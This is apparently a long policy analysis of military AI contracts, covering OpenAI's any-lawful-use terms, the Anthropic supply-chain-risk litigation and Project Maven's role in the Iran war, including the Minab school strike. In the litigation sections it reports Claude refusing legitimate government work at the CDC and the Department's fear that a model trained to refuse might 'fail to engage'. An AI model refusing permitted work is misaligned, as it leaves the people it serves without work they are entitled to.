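| Domestic surveillance (added 2 March) | Intentional surveillance of US persons and nationals, including with bought data | Data on Americans that comes in by the way, and other people in the country |
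| Intelligence agencies (added 2 March) | Use by the Department's own agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA) | Use by other units, or by these agencies under a new agreement |

Nearly every prohibition in the middle column depends on another rule to define what it forbids. The exceptions are the two prohibitions added in March, though the one on surveillance begins with the words "consistent with applicable laws".

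OpenAI describes its limits as broader than the contract clauses make them. Its "red line" rules out any use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, but the clause applies only where some other rule requires human control. OpenAI responds that its models run only in the cloud, and that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. Running only in the cloud does rule out use in a missile that has to work without a data link. The argument is less convincing for a drone with a good connection, which could in principle take its instructions from a data centre.

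The most valuable promise may be that the contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", which OpenAI says would hold the Department to those rules even if it later loosened them. The published text only partly supports this, as Tillipman noted in Washington Technology. It cites the directive on autonomous weapons by its date, 25 January 2023, but gives at most the year of passage for the surveillance laws, which Congress has amended many times since.

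OpenAI says it could end the contract if the Department breaks the terms. But the Department is the first to decide whether a breach has occurred, because it interprets the laws that the clauses refer to. OpenAI can disagree with the Department's lawyers, but a formal dispute would take months or years, and by then the Department would have finished the operation. Anthropic had asked for bans that would apply even where the government thought a use was lawful.

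Termination is also an imprecise remedy because it withdraws the model from harmless work too, and it may not be available. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that if Anthropic had told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would have used "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready.

Even clauses that repeat existing law let OpenAI complain that the Department broke a promise made to it, although OpenAI could hardly sue over a stranger's right to privacy. OpenAI also restated its three red lines in principles it published on 8 July, the day Hegseth's deadline ran out, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

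### Why "lawful" settles less than it seems to

Few military uses of AI are clearly illegal, as a former CIA lawyer points out in In Re Arkansas' *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts*. US statutes ban some weapons, such as biological ones, but none of those bans concern AI, and courts have decided very few cases that would clarify the law. A buyer that does something only arguably illegal doesn't break a contract clause that permits any lawful use.

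The lawyer's most extreme example is a fleet of armed drones, stationed around the world and programmed to attack a country's leader whenever the software calculates that this would serve American interests. He thinks this should be illegal, but also that government lawyers could make a respectable case that it is legal. It is hard to see who would have the right to sue before an attack. The example illustrates how far a determined lawyer could stretch the word "lawful". It is not a forecast, since he chose it to startle and is an open critic of the Department's current leaders.

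Much of the legal reasoning is secret as well. Military and intelligence agencies buy large sets of personal data from commercial brokers. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that the government needs a warrant to obtain a person's phone location records from the phone company. Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*, points out that the executive branch has never published its legal reasoning for buying similar data without a warrant, and that no independent court has reviewed the practice. He recalls the Justice Department memos, written after the attacks of September 2001, that approved dragnet surveillance and torture. Officials treated those memos as law for years before the government withdrew them as unsound.

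The executive can rewrite many of the rules by itself. Trump's June memorandum replaced the previous administration's memorandum on AI in national security and the guidance issued under it. Hegseth's January strategy set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not found in a statute. An any-lawful-use clause that refers to current rules gets weaker each time the Department relaxes one of them, and the supplier has no say in those changes.

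### One request, from the analyst to the commander

Bulk data purchases are an example of how these gaps combine. US Special Operations Command once bought location data that came from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. Laperruque calculates that if only 1% of them were Americans, the military acquired location data on nearly a million Americans without setting out to track any.

Suppose a US command guards a stretch of the southern border. To find the routes of a foreign smuggling group, it buys a month of location records for 2 million phones, of which 1.2 million belong to Americans. An analyst asks an OpenAI model to list every phone that crossed the area at night at least five times and to describe where each one is during the day.

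The command's lawyer starts with the purchase. The executive branch regards such purchases as legal, and the lawyer follows that view. The ban on use by intelligence agencies doesn't help either, because this command isn't one. (Laperruque asks what would stop the NSA from having another unit run a task on its behalf. The public terms don't address this.)

The contract also bans intentional surveillance of Americans. The lawyer can argue that the command is looking for foreign smugglers and acquired the Americans' records only incidentally. OpenAI could answthat buying 1.2 million Americans' records cannot be accidental. But the contract as published does not define "intentionally", and OpenAI is not present when the lawyer advises the command.

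The lawyer might add that sorting the records isn't surveillance. The government has long maintained that "surveillance" means collecting data, not searching data it already has. OpenAI probably has the better argument here, since the March terms mention the "use" of bought personal information as well as its purchase. But it can make that argument only if it learns of the request. Its filters would process phone identifiers and coordinates without names, which may look like any other logistics problem.

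The model returns 400 phones. Some belong to foreign visitors or to immigrants without papers, whom the phrase "US persons and nationals" does not cover. The commander must then decide whether to pass the list to the border police, which is a separate question under the Posse Comitatus Act. If the lawyer approves that too, several hundred people, many of them Americans, are under investigation because of a query that the Department regards as within the contract.

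The contract does have some force. If the analyst entered an American journalist's name and asked for her movements, that would be deliberate tracking on any natural reading, and a cautious lawyer would refuse. The Department decides for itself on cases that fall between hers and the list of 400 phones, and OpenAI may never learn what it decided.

### Directive 3000.09 and autonomous weapons

For autonomous weapons, both Department officials and the OpenAI contract rely on Directive 3000.09, which the Department issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator.

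The US Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons requires designers to build autonomous weapons so that the people in charge can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when to use force, and to test the weapons in realistic conditions. Senior officials must also review some autonomous weapons before formal development begins, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive that review when the military need is urgent. Army Recognition's *US DoD updates autonomy in weapons system directive* reported that the 2023 revision clarified which weapons need the review.

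The directive does not require a person to approve each shot, and it bans nothing outright. Michael Horowitz, whose office worked on the revision, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023). It also barely applies to a chatbot that suggests targets to an analyst, because a person still chooses the target.

This matters a great deal for the OpenAI contract, which bars the company's models from directing autonomous weapons only where some rule "requires human control". The main rule on the subject requires human judgement, at a level the Department considers appropriate. A commander could exercise that judgement by deciding where and when to launch, hours before the weapon strikes. The former CIA lawyer concludes that the weapons clause achieves effectively nothing. That is a little harsh, because the same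 paragraph also commits the Department to testing, but it is hard to name a weapon that the clause would rule out.

The directive is also due to change. Trump's June memorandum gave the Department 90 days, until 3 September, to update it and ordered yearly reviews. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that a hurried revision could endanger American troops and allies if it cut testing short or left less room for human judgement. The revision was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* discussed what it should contain. The Department does not appear to have published a new version since.

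The Department also has softer rules below the directive. In a 2021 memo, it set out six tenets for "responsible AI", including oversight and real-time monitoring. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, surveyed officials from ten of the Department's more than 300 AI projects and published the results on 14 October 2026. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) recounts that most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. But four of the ten said their project's requirements didn't match the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The office that teaches the tenets had filled three of its ten posts.

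Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. Still, officials who don't know whether anyone will monitor a system can't promise much about how it will be used later.

### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also requires any member state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United States never joined the protocol, but its own policy requires legal reviews of new weapons, and Directive 3000.09 repeats the requirement for autonomous ones.

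Reviewers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes needless suffering by design, and whether its users can aim it at a military target and limit its effects. They judge the weapon by how the state normally expects to use it, so a rifle passes even though a soldier could shoot a prisoner with it. The commander and the commander's lawyers separately judge whether a particular attack is lawful at the time.

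That approach suits a rifle better than a general-purpose model. A ministry that buys a chatbot to draft memos has not obviously acquired a weapon, so it may see nothing to review. If analysts later use the same chatbot to pick targets, the ministry has arguably adopted a new method of warfare and must review it. But the change in use involves no new purchase that would prompt a review. The treaty also does not require a state to publish its reviews or even to say that it held one.

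In the United States, the reviews may also be getting faster. The Department has told lawyers to finish reviews of counter-drone weapons generally within ten days of receiving the information they need, according to an announcement reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Ten days may be plenty for a jammer similar to one already reviewed, but for a system that learns from data and behaves differently in new surroundings, the lawyers would depend almost entirely on tests that others had run.

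### What Congress has and has not done

Each year Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act, which sets policy for the armed forces. The act for fiscal year 2024 requires the Department to tell the defence committees within 30 days when it changes Directive 3000.09. The act for 2026, the latest to become law, bars the Department from using models made by the Chinese developer DeepSeek and orders it to set up a common way of assessing AI models. None of these provisions sets a general limit on what the Department may do with a model it has approved.

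The act for 2027 could change that. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved rules on autonomous weapons and military AI, partly out of unease at the administration's policy changes, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The House committee's version mostly tells the Department to update its directive and leaves the details to the Department.

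The House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 in July. In the Senate, a motion to take up the other bill failed, and Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that the Senate had not returned to it by mid-November. Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* noted that leaders of the two committees were still working on a compromise after Thanksgiving. If they don't finish before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, both bills will expire and the work will start again under the Democrats, who won both chambers in November.

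### Who should set the limits

When Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions, the administration accused it of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The presidential memorandum of June makes the argument more carefully. It attributes Americans' trust in their armed forces to an unbroken chain of command and accountability, which runs from the voters through elected and military leaders to the people who carry out the mission. A company is not in that chain. Its executives are unelected and may know little about the operation they are restricting, and they could change their policy or sell the company in the middle of a war.

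OpenAI accepts much of this. Altman told his employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions," and the company's July principles describe its role as helping to inform such decisions, "not make them alone".

Tillipman replies that a contract is a poor substitute for a law. A contract binds only its signatories, who negotiate most of it in private and can rewrite it quickly. OpenAI's terms on surveillance changed over a few days because the public was angry, and a later change could reverse this when the public isn't paying attention. Competition also weakens any limits a supplier negotiates. Altman predicted that at least one rival, which he assumed would be xAI, would tell the government, "We'll do whatever you want." A statute would bind the Department whichever company it bought from.

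The government is right that a supplier shouldn't make the final decision on how a country fights. Congress should therefore set the limits, but it has barely begun. Until Congress sets them, an any-lawful-use clause transfers the supplier's power over the system's use to the officials who want to use it, and voters gain very little.

The former CIA lawyer suggests that, in the interim, contracts should set out procedures instead of referring to the law. The supplier would get to review any new kind of use and could withdraw its product from a bad one, and a person would have to take a meaningful part in any decision by an autonomous weapon. This would avoid arguments over what "lawful" means. But it would also give the supplier the kind of power that the June memorandum tells agencies to refuse, so the Department is unlikely to agree.

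A statute would have some of the same weaknesses as a contract. The executive would still interpret it first, often in secret. For about a decade, the NSA collected Americans' phone records nationwide under a law on business records, and most of the public learned of it only from a leak. Congress would therefore have to list forbidden uses and also give someone outside the chain of command the right to see what the Department asks its models to do.

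## What happened when a supplier insisted on limits?

The Department stopped buying from Anthropic after the company refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. In March 2026 the Department banned Anthropic's products from its own systems and from its contractors' military work. In August a federal court ruled that the government had broken the law, but in September another upheld the ban under a different statute, so the ban remains in force.

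Anthropic and the Department each had to tell a court what they feared, and their filings are the best public evidence of how a supplier and a military buyer can be uncertain about each other. Anthropic could not know what the Department would do with Claude, nor could the Department know whether Claude would refuse a task or whether Anthropic would alter or withdraw the model.

### Two limits that Anthropic would not drop

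The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Department's chatbot portal. The Department told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare (which the press usually calls fully autonomous weapons).

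From December to early March, Dario Amodei and Under Secretary Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language. Amodei gave different reasons for the limits on surveillance and on weapons. He thought that AI makes kinds of surveillance possible that existing law "was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He also worried that Claude wasn't reliable enough for weapons, given how grave a mistake could be. A better model might remove the objection about weapons, but the one about the law would remain because a more capable model would make lawful surveillance more powerful.

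Michael says that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told the Department to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. He later described this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". The offer loosened the limits, since without it no exceptions would have been possible, though a commander would have good reason to dislike phoning a company in the middle of an operation. The court found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any other say over operations.

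### A question about an operation

In January 2026 US forces captured the Venezuelan leader, Nicolás Maduro. Claude was reportedly part of the operation (Al Jazeera, relayed in Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*), but public accounts don't establish what it did.

In a comment to a software vendor that supports the Department's operations, an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in a military operation. The California court did not name the operation. Before the government took its first measures on 27 February, the day before the war with Iran began, Amodei had told the Department that he did not object to the operation. The most likely candidate is therefore the operation in Venezuela.

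Michael took the comment as a warning. He wrote in a memo that Anthropic's leaders had questioned, during active military operations, a use "clearly permitted" under their existing terms. The court could not tell from the evidence whether the executive had doubted the operation's legality, its morality or Claude's ability to do the job. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use.

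This is weak evidence that Anthropic would sabotage anything, but better evidence of how little each side knew about the other. Anthropic could not see the Department's prompts, so an executive who wondered about Claude's part in an operation had to raise it with a contractor. A commander who heard about the comment could reasonably wonder whether the next one would come before an operation instead of after.

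### From the ultimatum to the removal order

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Department had many other suppliers that had never raised them. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, Hegseth said, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Department, the Department's partners and other agencies, or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the limits. It is hard to see how both threats could be sincere, since they treat Claude as both too dangerous to use and essential to national security.

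Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Department the access it wanted. But he accepted that the Department makes military decisions, and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

The next afternoon President Trump used social media to tell every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, though agencies such as the Department had six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Civilian agencies began cutting off Claude the same day.

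The paperwork came afterwards. Michael's memo, four pages long, is dated 2 March. On 3 March Hegseth signed the formal designations under two procurement statutes, and Anthropic received them on 4 March. That same morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The Department's chief information officer then ordered all its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. (The California court dates the order to 5 March. The appeals court in Washington dates it to 6 March, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).)

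Anthropic sued on 9 March. It had to file in two courts because challenges under the newer of the two statutes go straight to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the measures before her. In April, the D.C. Circuit declined to do the same. As quoted in MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*, the court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war. Contractors could therefore keep using Claude, but not in their work for the Department.

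### Could Anthropic alter Claude or switch it off?

The Department made its most alarming claim in a court declaration of 17 March, in which Michael called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. Anthropic's chief science officer and its head of public sector answered that the company cannot do this, because it has no access to a copy of Claude already running on the Department's systems.

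The government offered nothing to rebut this. In his next declaration, a week later, Michael did not repeat the claim and discussed only the risk in new versions. Government lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access "is not DoW's true concern".

The lawyers' remaining worry was that Anthropic could train the next version of Claude to behave in ways that reflect the company's own moral judgements, and that the Department might not notice. Anthropic does have this power, as does every company that trains a model. But the Department decides when to install a new version, and it tests each one first. It had also audited its existing Claude models for tampering, and it did not claim in court to have found any.

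Anthropic can also withdraw Claude slowly by not supplying the next version. The copies already installed would keep working but gradually fall behind what rivals' armed forces use. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier, which suggests he did not plan to leave it stranded. Still, an offer in an email doesn't bind a future chief executive, and the Department could not be certain of the company's later intentions either.

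The Department's strongest point is about refusals. The best documented ones were at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. They came from the commercial model, not Claude Gov, and nothing in the California case suggests that the agency thought them malicious or was unhappy with how Anthropic handled them. They show that Claude can refuse legitimate government work, but they are weak evidence of how often Claude Gov would.

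Tests can reduce this uncertainty, but mainly for requests like the ones tested. Suppose testers give Claude Gov 3,000 planning requests and it refuses none. If later requests resemble those, the testers can be about 95% confident that it will refuse fewer than 1 in 1,000. But the result gives them almost no help in predicting what it will do if a commander asks for something very different, such as a plan for a drone swarm over a crowded city.

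The Department would have the same problem with ChatGPT or Grok. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology is no riskier than any other "black box" model, meaning one whose inner workings nobody can fully inspect. But Anthropic, unlike the others, had announced two things it would not agree to. The two courts disagreed about whether this was a sign that the company might train Claude to refuse more or a sign that it is open about its objections.

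### Why the two courts disagreed

This is partly because they applied different statutes. Both statutes let the Department exclude a supplier as a "supply chain risk", but Congress defined the risk more broadly in the newer one, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

| | Northern District of California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
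| Who might cause the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Do restrictions that a supplier states openly qualify? | No | Yes, if the supplier can build them into the model |
| Why the government acted, in the court's view | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
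| Result | Designation set aside | Exclusion upheld, 2 to 1 |

Judge Lin read the older statute as aimed at hidden acts, such as malicious code, and not at a company that argues openly about its contract. Even giving the Department great deference, she saw no basis for suspecting Anthropic of covert sabotage. She wrote that a supplier does not become an adversary just because it "asks probing questions or stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms".

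She also found that the Department had skipped required steps. Hegseth had to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but he only asserted that none were available. The Department's rules require a risk assessment from its under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with the company he was assessing.

Lin based her finding of retaliation mostly on timing and on what officials said. Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years, and in that time the Department had given the company a Top Secret clearance. It recorded no supply chain concern until after the dispute became public. Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" in his announcement, and Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that the government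 wanted to make an example of a critic, which the First Amendment forbids. But she also said the Department is free to choose its AI supplier.

In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, focused on the word "manipulate". Anthropic argued that the nearby words "sabotage" and "maliciously" show that Congress meant hostile acts. The majority rejected this because "manipulate" does not always imply a bad motive, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Anthropic's petition for rehearing, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, quotes the majority's definition as "arrange, operate, or control", so that the statute "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Under this definition, Anthropic manipulates Claude if it trains the model not to perform a task, however good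 its reasons.

As evidence of a risk, the majority cited tasks that Claude had refused to do for government users and the dispute over an overseas operation. Katsas thought Anthropic could use training to enforce the limits in its contracts and was prepared to do so. He therefore thought the Department could reasonably fear that a critical defence system might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

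This is compatible with the California court's finding that Anthropic's usage policy was "purely contractual" and that the company could not enforce it by technical means. Anthropic can train reluctance into its next model even though it cannot police the one already installed. Neither the Department nor the majority seems to have pointed to a case in which Claude Gov refused something because of the two limits.

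Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had said she did not see "any evidence of maliciousness" by the company, according to Bloomberg Government. In her dissent, she argued that Congress meant to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to punish an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must agree "to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

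The wording gives the majority some support, since Congress wrote "any person" where the older statute uses "an adversary". But the majority's reading of "manipulate" covers every developer, because they all train their models to refuse something. It also seems to cover the filters that OpenAI says it may update at will. The main limit left is the Secretary's judgement about which supplier is a risk. According to the summary by Krumins and Ligon (2026) in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority thought that weighing the risks of new technology was his job.

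The different statutes don't explain the disagreement about motive, but it matters that Lin was judging a much broader set of measures. A fear that Claude will refuse orders in battle could justify keeping it out of the Department's own systems, but not banning it from the agency that regulates housing finance or forbidding a shipbuilder to use it for payroll. The argument that the motive was retaliation is therefore stronger for the wider ban than for the exclusion that survived. It still has some force for the exclusion, because the Department relied on much the same reasons for both, including its complaints about the press.

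The courts also disagreed about whether Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first. Lin thought so, because the company could easily have corrected the claim about a back door. The D.C. Circuit majority thought prompt notice and a chance to object afterwards were enough, and that hearing from Anthropic earlier "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision. The second point is probably true, but it raises doubts about how the Department assesses risks.

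The Department could simply have ended its own contract with Anthropic. The Department's lawyers replied that this would not remove Claude from products that other contractors supply. This is a serious argument because Claude first reached the Department through integrators such as Palantir. Lin answered that Michael's memo never mentioned this problem and that ordinary procurement rules already cover risky subcontractors.

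### Is the Department still using Claude?

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance. News coverage up to early December reported no decision.

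The Department said in October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. But when CNBC asked Michael on 20 November whether the Department was using Claude at all, he ruled out only certain uses. Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes his answer as "Not for sort of war activities, not for our supply chain activities", and not for the things Anthropic refuses to do.

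Cyber defence is the most likely one. In April, a month after the removal order, the Department's National Security Agency was starting to use Mythos, an Anthropic model that is especially good at finding software flaws, according to news reports cited by the California court. Michael told CNBC in May that Mythos was "a separate national security moment". On 1 December, unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that public-sector security teams approved by Anthropic could now use a newer version, Claude Mythos 5.2, on Amazon's cloud for US government work. It is unclear whether any of those teams work for the Department.

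The Department has probably stopped using Claude for targeting and operational planning, after using it in the Iran war. It is much less certain that the Department has stopped using every Anthropic model. If the company were a likely saboteur, a tool that searches government software for weaknesses would be among the last things the government should accept from it. Lin made a similar point about the government's interest in Mythos.

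### What other suppliers can now bargain for

A supplier that refuses a clause now risks losing the rest of its military business as well as the contract. Suppose a company earns $100 million a year from the Department directly and $400 million from contractors that use its model in military work. If refusing endangers only its own contract, the company can lose at most $100 million a year. A one in four chance of also being excluded from the contractors' work adds $100 million a year to the expected loss, a quarter of the $400 million. A company that was only just willing to refuse before would now accept the clause.

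Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it 50% to 100% of its defence-related revenue and several billion dollars in 2026. Those figures come from a party to the lawsuit, and Lin's injunction kept most of the measures from taking full effect. Even so, more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about being associated with it, and one partner switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which was not military. Trade associations of government contractors told the court that their members feared similar treatment.

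Lin's ruling does limit the penalty. While it stands, the government may not extend a dispute over military terms to every federal agency, or to everything a contractor does. A company with large civilian sales can therefore afford to refuse. Adevărul reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, two months after losing in Washington. A start-up that sells mainly to armed forces doesn't have large civilian sales to fall back on, and its investors would probably tell it to sign.

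A supplier's bargaining power also depends on how easily the buyer can replace it. The Department accepted Anthropic's limits when Claude was, by public accounts, the first large language model on its classified networks. By February 2026 Hegseth could point to other suppliers, and OpenAI signed within hours of the ban. The interest in Mythos suggests that a company with a capability nobody else can match may still be able to negotiate. But such leads tend to be short, and the Department can wait for a rival to catch up.

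Several suppliers could hold out together, but each would gain by being the first to give in. Michael praised the September ruling because "no private company will insert their opinions in the chain of command". Excluding suppliers' opinions gives a buyer worried about refusals more certainty, but it also deprives the public of one of the few parties with both a reason to object to a use and the technical knowledge to explain why.

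The D.C. Circuit's reading may also make suppliers less candid, because a company that openly states its limits gives the Department evidence against it. Quietly training the same reluctance into a model breaks the same rule, but the Department may not notice until the model refuses something, possibly during a battle. A commander would much rather learn of that reluctance in a contract negotiation.

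## What does the record of use show?

The public record shows that armed forces have used AI systems for purposes that no one announced when the forces acquired them, and that suppliers have often learned of those uses late, from journalists. It doesn't show how common this is. In the four best-documented cases, described below, no public source establishes that an AI system chose a target and attacked it without a human decision.

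| Case | Stated purpose or limits | Later use | When outsiders learned | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven | Finding objects in drone video | Finding targets for air strikes and planning the attacks | The project in 2018, its role in strikes by 2024 | Good, from named officials |
| Claude in the Iran war | Intelligence work allowed, lethal autonomous warfare barred | Part of the platform that helped plan strikes | The press by March 2026; Anthropic still lacked details in June | Good on its presence, poor on what it did |
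| Microsoft's cloud in Israel | Commercial services, with mass surveillance of civilians barred | Storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls | August 2025, about three years after it began | Leaks, which Microsoft partly confirmed |
| Open models in China | None, since the users simply download them | Military chatbots and planning research | 2024, from published papers | Good on research, poor on use by troops |

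### Project Maven since Google left

The Department set up Project Maven in April 2017 because it had far more drone video than its analysts could watch. Google joined as a supplier that year. The public and most of Google's staff learned of this from the press in March 2018. Google said its software only flagged images for people to review and was for "non-offensive uses only". More than 3,000 employees signed a letter of protest, and in June 2018 the company announced it would let the contract expire.

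Nobody has shown that the military used Google's part of the software to plan a strike. But Maven continued with other companies, above all Palantir. In February 2024 Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, told Bloomberg that image recognition had helped find targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria that month. She said people checked the software's suggestions, and that when her command tried letting software propose attack plans and weapons, the software often did worse than people.

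Two years later the Department was using software for that kind of planning in a war. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that Cameron Stanley, the Department's chief AI officer, described Maven at a Palantir conference in March 2026. He said it identified the friendly unit best placed to strike a target and drew up courses of action, including the direction of attack and the munitions.

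Maven also spread to more people and more routine work. A 2024 contract extended it to thousands of users at five combatant commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). By September 2026 it had more than 100,000 users (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Department's AI chief said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). Marines now file their situation reports through it, and every Marine command has had access since 1 October (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Its data now include troop records and supply chains (The Vanguard USA, *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons*).

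Poland also bought Maven in November 2026 (Adamowski, 2026, *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*), so another government now decides when to use it and for what.

The evidence for this growth is good because most of it comes from officials' own announcements. But it covers features and user numbers, with little about particular decisions. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons, and it has since returned to military work. Its earlier withdrawal left the Department without one supplier for some years, but doesn't seem to have changed what Maven became.

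### What Claude did in the Iran war

US forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war and 13,000 by 6 April. Manson and Chang report in *Don't know if Claude AI used in strike at Iran school* that Central Command used Maven, which included Claude and other AI tools, for these strikes.

Claude's presence in Maven is well established, but its contribution is unclear. Manson and Chang write that the tools helped to generate "points of interest" and speed up decisions. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, says that Claude scanned and summarised documents. The Decoder relays a bigger claim, that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. US forces struck about the same number, so someone may have credited Claude with everything that passed through Maven. Court filings in June 2026 revealed that the Department had also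 used a government version of Grok in Maven during the war.

In June, Amodei told Bloomberg that he did not know whether Claude had played a part in the 28 February strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab, but that the use didn't violate Anthropic's policies. He also thought the principle that a human makes the final decision "was obeyed here". He may well be right about that, but Anthropic had no way to check, so his assurance rests on what the Department and the press have told the public.

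Anthropic had agreed to intelligence work and knew its customer was an army, so this case doesn't show a buyer breaking its word. But Anthropic could not know in advance that the work would support one of the fastest bombing campaigns in recent decades, or what would happen in Minab.

### How a school became a target

Airwars (2026), which records civilian deaths in war, has named at least 157 people killed at the school, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that a US air strike hit the school with two cruise missiles, and that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. The Trump administration has not publicly accepted responsibility.

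Most of what the public knows about the cause comes from unnamed officials. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* summarises a Bloomberg investigation that drew on more than two dozen of them. On their account, the school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Builders had walled it off by 2017, and a satellite image from 2018 showed a football pitch and play markings. Some US analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but logged them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. That database still listed the site as a military facility. The site was fed into Maven under that label and came out among the targets recommended for the first day.

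The officials also said that some personnel had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir responded that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts said that users often come to misunderstand what the contract for such a tool provides. If that happened with Maven, some of the people operating it were mistaken about what the Department had bought.

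The safeguards around the system had also changed. Hegseth had cut the Department's civilian-harm staff by about 90%, and the team at Central Command had gone from ten people to one. No specialist from that team reviewed the site, though such a review wasn't mandatory. Anyone who assessed Maven's risks when the team had ten people would have based their assessment on different safeguards from those in place when the system was used in the war.

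Officials outside the Department have learned very little. On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth about AI's role in the Iran school strike, and the Department declined to answer publicly while it investigated. AP (2026) reported in July that the military had almost immediately had evidence of what happened. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* cited unnamed sources who said the inquiry had been nearly complete for months. The Department says it is still investigating.

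### Did AI choose the school?

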